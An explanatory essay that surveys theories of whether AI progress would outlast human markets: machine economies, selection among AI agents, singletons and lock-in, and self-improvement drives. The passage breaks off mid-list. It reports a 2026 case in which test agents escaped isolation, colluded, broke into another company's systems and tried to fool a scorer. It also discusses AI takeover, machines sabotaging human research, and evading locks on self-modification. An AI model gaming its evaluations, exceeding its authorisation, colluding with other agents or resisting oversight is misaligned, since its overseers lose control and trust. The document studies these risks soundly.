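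AI could also make capital more powerful than it is now. Talent is difficult to buy today because exceptional people are rare, hard to recognize and often uninterested in the highest offer. The rocket company Blue Origin started before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet fell far behind. If the best researcher were a program, anyone with enough computers could run copies of it. Owners of capital would then have less need to find and persuade exceptional people.

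The best reply to the argument from scarcity is that there might not be many parties to trade with each other. The first superintelligent system might become a singleton before anyone built another, or several systems might agree to combine their goals and act as one. A singleton would still have to choose between uses for its resources, but it could calculate which to choose, and it might have better ways to find out what people want than watching what they buy. But the abilities of AI systems are very uneven in 2026. If that continues, several powerful systems could coexist, with none dominant, for long enough to establish trade among themselves.

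Even a single planner would probably use something like prices. In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was helping a plywood manufacturer plan its production when he found that the best plan implies a value for every scarce input, equal to the extra output that one more unit of it would allow. If one more hour on a machine would allow ten more sheets of plywood, nobody should give up more than ten sheets to get it. A planner could use such values to decide whether a chip should run experiments or control a factory, without anyone paying for anything. Scarcity is therefore a good reason to expect prices as a method of calculation, but prices that people or machines pay also require separate owners.

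### Whether customers are the only test

Customers might also be needed to tell whether AI is improving. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that machines may automate AI research but doubts that machines confined to a data centre would learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A laboratory without customers would make benchmark scores its target.

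Reed observes that AI systems mostly get good at what they practise. Companies that build practice environments for them describe an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single weakness, which would make little sense if skills transferred easily between tasks. For most tasks, though, there is nothing to practise on. Programmers have left behind vast amounts of their actual work in the form of code, but negotiators and company founders have left behind mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Making a program learn far more from each example would not help with tasks that have no examples.

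Reed doesn't think simulation would fill the gap, because the machines would need to know what success looked like. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Markets would be harder still to simulate. Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. Even buyers don't fully know what they will choose until they face the choice, so no simulator could look it up.

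Cunningham and colleagues suggest that machines might escape this trap if, while trying to improve their benchmark scores, they discovered a method for learning very quickly from experience. They could then be deployed without knowing how to do most jobs and learn them at work, as capable people do. Reed replies that the machines could not tell which learning method was best without a varied supply of real problems to test it on. Patel's proposal to use unfamiliar video games answers part of this objection, since games are cheap and varied. But most games have clear rules and scores, unlike negotiations.

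Reed's argument also supports the need for contact with the world better than it supports the need for markets. One of his examples is choosing the drone design that would most help Ukraine, which an army can learn by flying the drones. Similarly, a hospital can learn whether a treatment works without selling it. Reed also accepts that AI companies might recreate parts of the economy for themselves, slowly and at great expense. Buyers are necessary only where success means giving them what they want. Machines that no longer sold to people could be bad at predicting human tastes and still get better at designing chips.

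## The view that competition would go on among machines

Some writers expect competition among machines to keep driving AI development. In their view, machines would run the companies, the investment funds and perhaps the armies, and could sell to each other, while people would neither pay for the results nor enjoy them. Most of these writers consider this dangerous, but they disagree on whether the competition would need money.

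### A battery company without people

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander uses the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

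The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. Each change raises profits, so ordinary shareholders would approve. An automated venture capital fund becomes its owner, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies, which would dig mines, build factories and sell robots to each other. Output would grow as it does now, but no human would have any use for it.

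Investment matters most in this sequence, because owners can overrule managers. Alexander expected competition to automate investment too. Hedge fund managers keep part of the gains, so a fund without managers could offer savers a better return. He pointed to the DAO, a leaderless fund on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that invested according to its members' votes.

But people would still own such a fund, a problem Alexander recognized. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to people or to companies that sell to people. Companies can own each other, but he thought, though he wasn't certain, that people should always be the "stockholders of last resort".

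He could imagine people dropping out of the economy only by accident. A company that mined steel might accept mining robots as payment, and the robot maker might accept steel. The two could keep expanding together whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. Purposes might also get lost in long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from its human customers, and each layer preserved 99% (an invented figure) of the purpose it received, only about 37% would be left at the mine. In ordinary supply chains, though, buyers who get the wrong thing complain or stop paying, so errors don't simply pile up.

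Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen. He thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario depends on the conditions in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machines match people and growth becomes very fast without an early intelligence explosion.

### The production web

In Alexander's example, a closed loop of machine companies forms by accident. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which competition produces one. Technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Firms that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms negotiate faster, so they increasingly deal with each other. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities team up with robotic manufacturers that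 can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

One of these firms then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its members switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they once audited. Courts offer no remedy, because American competition policy focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting wonderful products at low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines don't.

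Critch retells the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves and stay in business. In one version, some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All the versions end the same way. He compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that in such cases we learn more from the structure of a market than from the choices of particular firms.

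In a faster version of this scenario, automated trading organisations discover that better bargaining software would earn them more, so they obtain computers from human companies to experiment with it. Many then start their own AI research programmes. They would keep improving AI even without curiosity or a wish for self-improvement, because better AI gets them better deals.

Each step in these stories depends on both technology and law.

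| Step | What the technology must do | What the law must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers and managers | Do whole jobs reliably for less than people cost | Software may make a company's decisions, at least with a human signature |
| Machines take over investment | Choose investments at least as well as fund managers | Savers may give a program full discretion; for people to drop out, a fund may exist with no human owner |
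| Automated companies trade mostly with each other | Make robots, factories and power equipment from raw materials | Contracts between programs are binding, or the machines have a substitute for courts |
| Payments bypass human-run banks | Run a currency that suppliers of land, ore and power accept | Governments permit the currency or fail to suppress it |
| Companies escape regulation | Defend their facilities or make people dependent on them | Regulators tolerate companies that keep consumer prices low |

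Replacing managers with software would require little legal change. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, but a director can sign whatever the software proposes. Ownership is a bigger obstacle. Alexander imagined a program that ran a taxi service, charged in bitcoins, and offered part of its income to anyone who supplied the computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but the service would continue. Such a program could control money without legally owning anything. Controlling a mine would be much harder, because the police could find it.

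Competition also doesn't explain why the owners would stop benefiting. An automated chief executive loyal to its shareholders would build factories and reinvest most of the profits, as a disloyal one would, but it would still pay the shareholders when they asked. In Critch's story, training has given the companies opaque objectives that only roughly match what anyone intended. Even with loyal software, boards might stop reviewing decisions because reviews take time and rival companies no longer do them. Researchers call this kind of slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

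The pressure to neglect people might weaken later. If the economy grew a thousandfold, the companies could give people as much as the whole world produces today, using only 0.1% of their own output. A rival that gave nothing would gain very little. The dangerous period would be earlier, when keeping people involved slows a company down a lot.

### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

Alexander credited the British philosopher Nick Land with inspiring his scenario. Land makes a much stronger claim, that capitalism and artificial intelligence are a single process. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* quotes his 1993 description of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources. His essay "Meltdown" (1994), as Epoch Magazine describes it, imagines a "technocapital singularity" in which markets,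 intelligence and machinery become so tightly integrated that capitalism seems to run by itself. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land criticizes two left-wing writers who wanted technological acceleration without capitalism, and calls the distinction between acceleration and capitalism "wholly artificial".

Bitcoin is one of Land's examples. In a passage quoted in 421's *Nick Land*, he calls it "techonomic" because people who use the system to make money also keep it running.

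Land thinks the research loop and the economic loop are the same. Markets reward more intelligent production, which makes markets faster and more demanding. People take part only until the process can run without them. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether AI development would outlast economic incentives.

History doesn't support equating the two so closely. AI research survived its winters of reduced funding, and the Soviet Union built advanced weapons with hardly any private capital. Land could answer that war is competition too, but then he would be claiming only that competition and technology reinforce each other, which few people would dispute. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of his idea of capital, finds that he describes real and important tendencies in capitalism, but that contradictions in his philosophy give good reason to doubt his claim that capital breaks away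 from human beings.

### Capital without workers

Writing as Marxists, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff describe a similar break in *Inhuman Power* (2019) and want to prevent it. Marx called machines "dead labour", the product of past work, and thought that only "living labour" could set them in motion. In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview with Justie, Dyer-Witheford says AI could erase this distinction. Machines would become the main force in production instead of a supplement to human workers. AI might also become a "general condition of production", something every business needs, as railways and electricity did before it.

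Dyer-Witheford calls the long-term result "capital's autonomization from the human". He describes it as the reverse of the period when capital drove people off the land and into factories. Over centuries, capital would push its workers aside and finally discard them. A chapter of the book also considers machines as capable as people or more so. Khreiche, in *Book Review*, writes that the chapter sets these machines against the background of a "human surplus species".

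Dyer-Witheford argues that companies adopt AI to escape the limits and demands of human workers, and may end up able to make profits without them. The "inhuman power" of the title is the market, which in the Marxist account already governs people's lives. Unlike Land, Dyer-Witheford thinks that identifiable companies and governments direct the process, and that people can therefore resist it by striking, protesting and refusing to use the technology.

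The argument assumes that AI is transforming production. Timcke is also a Marxist, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* explains the surge in AI investment mostly as a response to a crisis of falling profits and too much idle capital. If he is right, the spending of 2026 is poor evidence that capital is becoming able to grow without people.

### Selection without money

Machine companies in these accounts still buy, sell and accumulate. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes an argument that would hold without any of that. Natural selection, he points out, acts on any population that meets three conditions:

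- individuals vary;
- later individuals resemble earlier ones;
- some variants spread faster than others.

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions, and they don't involve genes or prices. AI systems could easily meet them. Developers adapt systems to different tasks, build new ones from old ones, and imitate those that succeed.

Suppose that 10% of AI agents act without asking a person for approval, and that users copy these agents 20% faster than the others in each round. These agents would make up half the population after about 12 rounds and more than 99% after 38. This would happen even if every copy were free. 38 human generations would take roughly a thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI systems could pass within minutes once they design their own successors.

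Hendrycks uses web browsers to illustrate selection outside biology. Internet Explorer had the advantage of Microsoft's monopoly, but users left it for browsers such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Users were choosing between free products, although the companies behind them hoped to make money in other ways.

He expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whatever their intent. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and would tend to do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the argument and forecasts that people will probably build an ecosystem of competing AI systems and struggle to control it.

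Selection favours whatever spreads, which may not be the most intelligent system. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that thrives without intelligence by making an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Among AI systems, small programs that take few resources to run might outnumber brilliant researchers, as might programs that are good at persuading people not to switch them off. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect AI systems to keep changing, but their capabilities would keep growing only if greater capability helped them spread. It probably would if they were competing for chips, power or security.

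### States that compete for military advantage

Military rivalry can also drive AI development without customers. Each side's progress gives the other a reason to continue, and governments can pay for the work through taxes or order people to do it.

Critch imagines two countries that build systems to detect an attack and retaliate automatically, until one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In his second version, officials make the final decision, but they act on the same false alarm, with the same result. He also describes a slower war in which both sides reluctantly build ever more lethal robots. Nobody in these stories wants the outcome or profits from it.

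But rivalry doesn't always keep a technology growing. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at roughly 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen below 13,000 by the early 2020s, although the main rivals still distrusted each other. Once each side could destroy the other, more warheads added little, and both could agree to reduce them. AI might be harder to limit, because no government would feel safe with the second-best system if a better one could find and disable its weapons.

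As long as people run governments, military rivalry remains a human incentive. It would become a competition among machines only if governments handed their strategic decisions to AI systems. Hendrycks expects both governments and companies to hand over their decisions, because those that refused would lose to those that didn't.

### Rules, winners and beneficiaries

Markets need someone to enforce property rights and contracts, and it isn't obvious who would do this for machines. The DAO, a fund designed to run without human judgement, had to rely on it within months. In June 2016, a few weeks after Alexander wrote about the fund, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about a third of its money. The code had allowed the transfer, but Ethereum's developers and most of its users agreed to alter the network's records so that investors could get their money back.

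More capable machines might enforce rules for themselves. Alexander suggested that automated companies could establish a rule of law to protect economic growth. In Critch's fast story, three rapidly expanding organisations avoid a conflict by dividing up the Earth and the space above it, and then fortify their shares. They have no court, but attacking would take a lot of resources. Countries deal with each other in much the same way and still trade. Without reliable enforcement, a machine company would spend more on defence and prefer making its own chips to trusting a supplier. There would be less trade and possibly slower research, but the companies would compete just as much.

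Competition might also end because one company wins. Suppose two machine companies start out equal, and one doubles in size every ten months while the other takes twelve. The faster company is four times as large as the slower one after ten years and sixteen times as large after twenty. The slower one can survive if it copies its rival's methods, which Hendrycks expects companies to do. He also expects many different AI systems to exist, because they can specialize and varied groups make better decisions. But one owner could run thousands of specialized systems, so a variety of systems is not a reason to expect many competitors.

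Critch accepts that a single power could cover the planet with factories, but he thinks rivals would be more likely to do it, since competition rewards speed. This reasoning doesn't show that they would remain rivals. If one of them defeated or absorbed the rest, it would be a singleton, and further progress would depend on its goals.

Another objection is that competition with no human beneficiary isn't economic at all. Alexander called his imaginary economy "utterly pointless" because its companies, unlike today's, would serve no purpose outside the economy. Some Marxists reach a similar conclusion from their theory of value, in which only human labour creates surplus value. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* concludes that a world of self-replicating robots would therefore have no surplus value and no capitalism. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don’t Create Value* defends the premise about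 labour by appealing to causal powers that only humans have.

Other writers on Marx are less sure. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Wright, a participant in the debate, conceding that an economy's costs can be measured in oil, corn or energy as well as in labour time. *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* observes that Marx's theory seems to predict that profits will fall to zero as machines replace workers, whereas people expect AI to raise profits. It suggests that automated industries might create demand for work that people do better, such as caring for others. This would rescue Marx's theory by keeping human workers in the economy, so the solution wouldn't apply to an economy without them.

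The theory of value doesn't determine whether machines would go on competing. The steel company and the robot company would have more steel and more robots each year, whether or not the increase counts as surplus value in Marxist theory. Whether economic incentives would remain depends on what the term means. If it means the prospect of satisfying or enriching people, AI development in a machine economy would continue without them. If it means the advantage of producing or trading better than a rival, they would be as strong as ever.

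### Which claims the view accepts

Those who expect machines to go on competing accept that AI progress could continue without human investors and customers if machines can replace human demand, but they deny that it could continue without any competition. They disagree about whether it requires trade. The companies in Alexander's and Critch's stories need trade, while Hendrycks's selection and military rivalry do not. The view does not imply that AI could progress without growth in spending, since machines that had to outdo each other would probably spend as much on chips and power as they could.

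## The view that whoever is in control would decide

Competition would no longer push AI forward if one company, government or machine defeated the rest. The winner could slow down or stop without any rival taking advantage. To forecast progress after a singularity, we would then need to know who was in charge and what they wanted.

### A world without rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he writes that it would be safe from rivals and would control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed. Bostrom also includes a moral code, if everyone follows it because its followers favour each other.

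Companies could compete within a singleton much as they do within a democratic country, and they might improve AI to win customers. But they would do so only as long as the singleton allowed it.

Bostrom explains how rivals counteract stagnation in a passage about the dangers of a singleton. When a country stagnates today, other countries may overtake or invade it. Some of its people leave, foreign technology gradually arrives, and reformers can point to more successful neighbours. None of this would happen to a singleton. Bostrom was warning about bad government, but the same reasoning applies to AI research. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could give up AI research without the worry about falling behind that a country would have had in 2026.

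Japan once came close to this position. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. Its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan could do without a powerful technology until outsiders arrived with it, which a singleton could prevent.

Without rivals, a singleton would have one less reason to continue developing AI, but it might still want better AI to cure diseases or settle other planets. It might also worry about alien civilisations, which could be more powerful than anything on Earth.

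Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. His main evidence is that people have organised on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. The trend is real, but the world still has about 200 countries and no world government. Bostrom also points out that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make central control harder.

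### How a decision could last

A decision to stop AI research would matter much less if the next ruler could reverse it. Human rulers grow old, officials have their own ambitions, and armies sometimes change sides. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of these weaknesses once it can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

Written laws record only a little of what lawmakers thought, so later generations have to guess how to apply them to new situations. An institution could instead preserve the memory of its purposes by storing an AI system that understood them in detail and could answer questions about them. Storing several copies would protect against accidental damage. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of containing a particular error, the chance that at least two contained it would be about 0.03%.

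AI systems could then replace the officials and soldiers. If their goals began to drift, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask it to judge. It could also ask many systems with slightly different experiences the same question and take a majority vote. With no serious rival, it could make enough loyal AI systems to watch anyone who might build a competing institution. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless something from outside stopped it or its own values led it to stop.

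Some rulers would have a reason to end AI progress. Systems that learn new things may also come to value new things, so research threatens anyone who wants to keep a set of goals fixed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very conservative institution could halt philosophy, or even technological progress in general. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. Much later, however, such a society might lack the technology to leave before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

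But an institution could just as easily preserve the goal of improving AI forever. The argument is about how long a choice could last and doesn't establish what the choice would be.

This view also depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its maker intended. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem. If it remains unsolved, they think AI systems with other goals could end up in charge, in which case human rulers' decisions would not last.

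They claim only that lasting institutions are feasible, not that people will build them. Still, they give a reason to expect something of the kind eventually. If society has a one in 1,000 chance each year of settling into a permanent state, the chance that it does so is about 63% within 1,000 years and more than 99% within 5,000. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls. Many of the permanent states might also include continued AI research.

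Rulers might also want stability much sooner. If AI accelerated politics and war as well as research, a person could live through centuries' worth of upheaval. Human leaders who wanted to keep their power, or just stay alive, would then have a selfish reason to slow things down.

### Having enough, and running out of improvements

Those in control might stop developing AI because they had what they wanted. A government that wanted everyone to be healthy, housed and well fed might achieve this with the AI it already had. More research would then bring new risks and very little benefit. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a very rich society could buy stability while everyone still lived in luxury.

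Not every modest-sounding goal can be satisfied, though. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI system whose only task is to clean the dust from one room. It could never be entirely certain that it had finished, so it might use a large share of the world's resources to keep checking. Other goals have no natural limit. A ruler who wanted as many happy people as possible would value the billionth planet as much as the second, and would want better AI for as long as it helped fill planets with happy people.

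Research could also end because there was little left to find. Physics limits how efficient computers can become, for example. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If computers were a million times less efficient than this, they could double their efficiency only about 20 times before they reached the limit. That would take 40 years at one doubling every two years, but less than two years at one a month. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle go further.

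Algorithms presumably have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are. Reaching them would end research regardless of what anyone decided. Growth could still continue, because whoever was in control could build more computers.

### Why almost any goal might favour improvement

If AI systems were in control, or had enough freedom to choose their own projects, the decision would depend on their goals. But the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems of any design, with almost any goals, would tend to improve themselves unless their makers explicitly counteracted the tendency.

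His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. If it makes its software more efficient once, it will play better in every later game. The same argument would apply if its goal were to prove theorems or make batteries. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case but adds that a system might not change itself in ways that people would like.

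In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro said that trying to prevent self-improvement was probably hopeless. He argued that a robot locked out of its own code would look for a way around the lock, and that one given an aversion to changing itself might build a second machine to make the changes for it.

The argument assumes that a system pursues its goals fairly consistently, which people often fail to do. Omohundro replies that inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without being any better off. A system that examined its own design would have a reason to remove such flaws. The argument also assumes that the system has time to benefit from improving itself. If the robot's owners were going to scrap it after the next game, it would gain nothing by spending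 a month improving its software.

Omohundro recognised that self-improvement was dangerous for the machine as well. A small mistake could alter its goals, so that a robot that loved books might end up burning them. He therefore expected machines to study themselves closely, write down their goals clearly, and think hard before changing anything. But he seems to have assumed that a careful machine would succeed in improving itself while keeping its goals.

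### The problem of a successor

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that assumption. People worry that a machine more capable than they are might have different goals and push them aside. Salib argues that a machine should worry about its own successor for exactly the same reason. (He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors. His argument requires only that AI systems behave as if they had fears and goals.)

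A machine seems to have a big advantage over people here, because it could copy its goal straight into its successor. But the goal that programmers write down and reward during training may not be the goal the system learns. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for opening locked chests. The chests always outnumbered the keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the system kept collecting keys it could not use. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Similarly, natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, but we mostly care about food, sex and so on.

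Salib applies this to a machine whose training rewards it for making paper clips. If it makes them by bending metal, it may come to value bending. It could train a successor with the same rewards, but the successor might discover that casting clips in a mould is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original machine would regard this as a disaster.

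Suppose the machine bends 1,000 clips a day and will run for 1,000 days. If it does not improve itself, it will bend a million clips. It could instead spend the first 100 days building a successor that works twice as fast. If the successor is certain to value bending clips, it will bend 1.8 million in the remaining 900 days, so the machine should build it.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the successor will take over the factory and cast clips instead. Building the successor would then result in only 900,000 bent clips on average, which is fewer than the machine would bend by itself, so the machine should not build it.

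The two cases differ only in whether the successor is assumed to keep the machine's goal. At this rate of improvement, building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it will keep the goal is more than about 56%. But if the successor worked ten times as fast as the original, an 11.2% chance would be enough. Salib's argument is therefore weaker for large improvements than for small ones, at least if the machine considers only the average outcome, though a cautious machine might still refuse to take the risk.

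The machine might also do better by waiting. If another 100 days of work would guarantee a successor with the right goal, it could expect 1.6 million bent clips, compared with 900,000 if it gambled at even odds now. This fits Salib's conclusion that machines would postpone self-improvement until they had solved alignment.

Salib considers several ways around the problem. A machine could retrain itself instead of building a successor, but retraining might change its goals just as much. In a shorter version of the argument, Salib adds that the changed machine would want to keep its new goals, so it would not change back. A machine could also make exact copies of itself. But if it values bending metal itself, each copy will value its own bending, and the copies will compete for the same metal. Faster hardware seems safer, although Salib thinks a big enough change in speed could alter a machine's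 priorities too. Getting the hardware might also mean building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

### Whether machines would wait

A machine will hold back from improving itself only if it recognises the risk. Salib therefore considers the six orders in which a machine could gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved version of itself. If it learned to align improved versions before it recognised the risk, it would improve itself without a pause. If it recognised the risk first, it would stop at some point and wait until it had solved alignment.

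Salib expects recognising the risk to be easier than improving the best AI, and alignment to be the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable machine might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress would level off once machines were roughly as capable as people, at least if the machines had any influence over it. People might then have time to solve alignment before more capable machines were built.

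A participant in a LessWrong forum discussion argues that if AI systems become able to improve themselves, their makers will simply have them do it. Anthropic had already begun doing this by 2026. Salib accepts that people might improve AI using narrow systems that have no awareness of their own goals, and he excludes these systems from his argument. A company that wanted to avoid AI systems reluctant to do this research would have good reason to build narrow ones.

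Recognising a risk doesn't always lead to restraint. Many AI developers think AI might be catastrophic, but they continue because they expect others to continue too. Salib thinks machines might cooperate better than people do. There might be only a few at first, and they might be able to inspect each other's code for cheating. They could even sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable. But if only one machine in ten didn't care whether its successors shared its goals, it would go ahead while the others waited. The natural selection that Hendrycks describes would then favour the reckless machines.

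Omohundro and Salib therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that greater ability would help a machine achieve almost any goal, and that the machine would try to keep the goal it has. They differ on how hard it would be for the machine to become more capable while keeping its goal.

### What current agents seem to pursue

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

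OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and could have passed by submitting answers that they worked out within hours. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the report that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

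These findings partly support Omohundro. The agents had a narrow goal, but they pursued it by gathering passwords, tools and access to other computers, because these are useful for many purposes. Agents also took part knowing that the attack was outside their instructions. But better tools and wider access are not the same as greater intelligence, and the agents had little time to benefit from slower improvements. In the paper clip example, spending 100 days to double the machine's speed produces more paper clips only if the machine has more than 200 days left when it starts. Agents that run for a few days would gain nothing from training a new model for months.

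The findings fit less well with Salib's expectation that copies would compete. One agent handed over its research to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to carry out experiments that might help the rest, although the organisers often recruited agents that had little budget left and so little to lose. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. Some agents also impersonated others, which led agents to start signing their messages. Still, the cooperation suggests that large numbers of AI systems can organise themselves within days, which Salib's machines would need to do to resist improvement together.

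One incident is limited evidence about future systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong version of the report. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the important questions of how training had produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

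The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the problem is more general. In lectures in late 2026, he argued that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He puts the chance that AI systems would take control at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

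If systems that cared only about scores took control, AI progress might not continue for long. Omohundro discussed a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in the part of its memory that counts its wins. It can change the number directly, without playing chess. After that, its main goal would be to protect its memory. This might require better security, and perhaps better AI while anyone could still threaten it, but the robot would have no other use for research. A robot whose goal was to win actual games would not take this shortcut. Two systems could therefore behave alike during training but make opposite decisions about AI research once they were free to choose.

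### Choosing to pause in 2026

People still had the final say over AI development in 2026, and they sometimes used it to stop work. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its tests because agents had gained too much access to its internal systems. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day the new agents were exchanging unauthorised messages again.

Longer pauses followed. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters then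 reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions cost money and caused delays, so companies can evidently act against their immediate commercial interests. But the decisions weren't clearly against their longer-term interests, since a company whose product breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers. The pauses were also limited to particular models or kinds of work, and the companies presented them as time to improve safeguards before continuing. The pauses are much better evidence that developers can delay AI than that they would give it up.

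Other decisions went the opposite way. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. In September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI* (2026).

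Anthropic's new policy resembles Bostrom's argument on a smaller scale. A company with close rivals feels unable to stop, while one with a big enough lead can at least consider it. A singleton would have the biggest lead possible. But the companies of 2026 also had investors to repay and customers to keep, so their behaviour is little evidence of what a ruler without investors or customers would want.

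## Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of computers

If investors abandoned AI, the data centres would still exist. Whoever controlled them could use AI systems to develop better algorithms for as long as the chips lasted and somebody paid for the electricity. Whether progress then sped up or slowed down would depend on how quickly ideas got harder to find, and economists have expressed this as a condition that researchers can, in principle, test against data.

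### From research to acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start with the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation and apply it to research that makes algorithms more efficient. The yearly gain in efficiency depends on how much research is done and how efficient the algorithms already are. Past progress can help researchers by providing better tools, or hold them back by using up the easy ideas.

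Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient while research effort stays the same. For efficiency to keep growing by the same percentage each year, the yearly gain also has to become 1% larger. The percentage falls if the gain increases by less than that, and if it increases by more, the percentage rises and progress accelerates with no added research effort. Economists who have studied industries from farming to semiconductors put the figure well below 1%, so these industries need more and more research to keep growing steadily.

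AI adds a second path. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI from the same training compute, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research makes algorithms more efficient. The strength of this path is the product of three elasticities, and the direct effect of past progress comes on top of it. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is greater than 1:

f + (p × u × c) > 1

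The letters stand for these elasticities:

- f is the response of the yearly gain to the efficiency that algorithms already have.
- p is its response to research effort.
- u is the response of research effort to AI capability.
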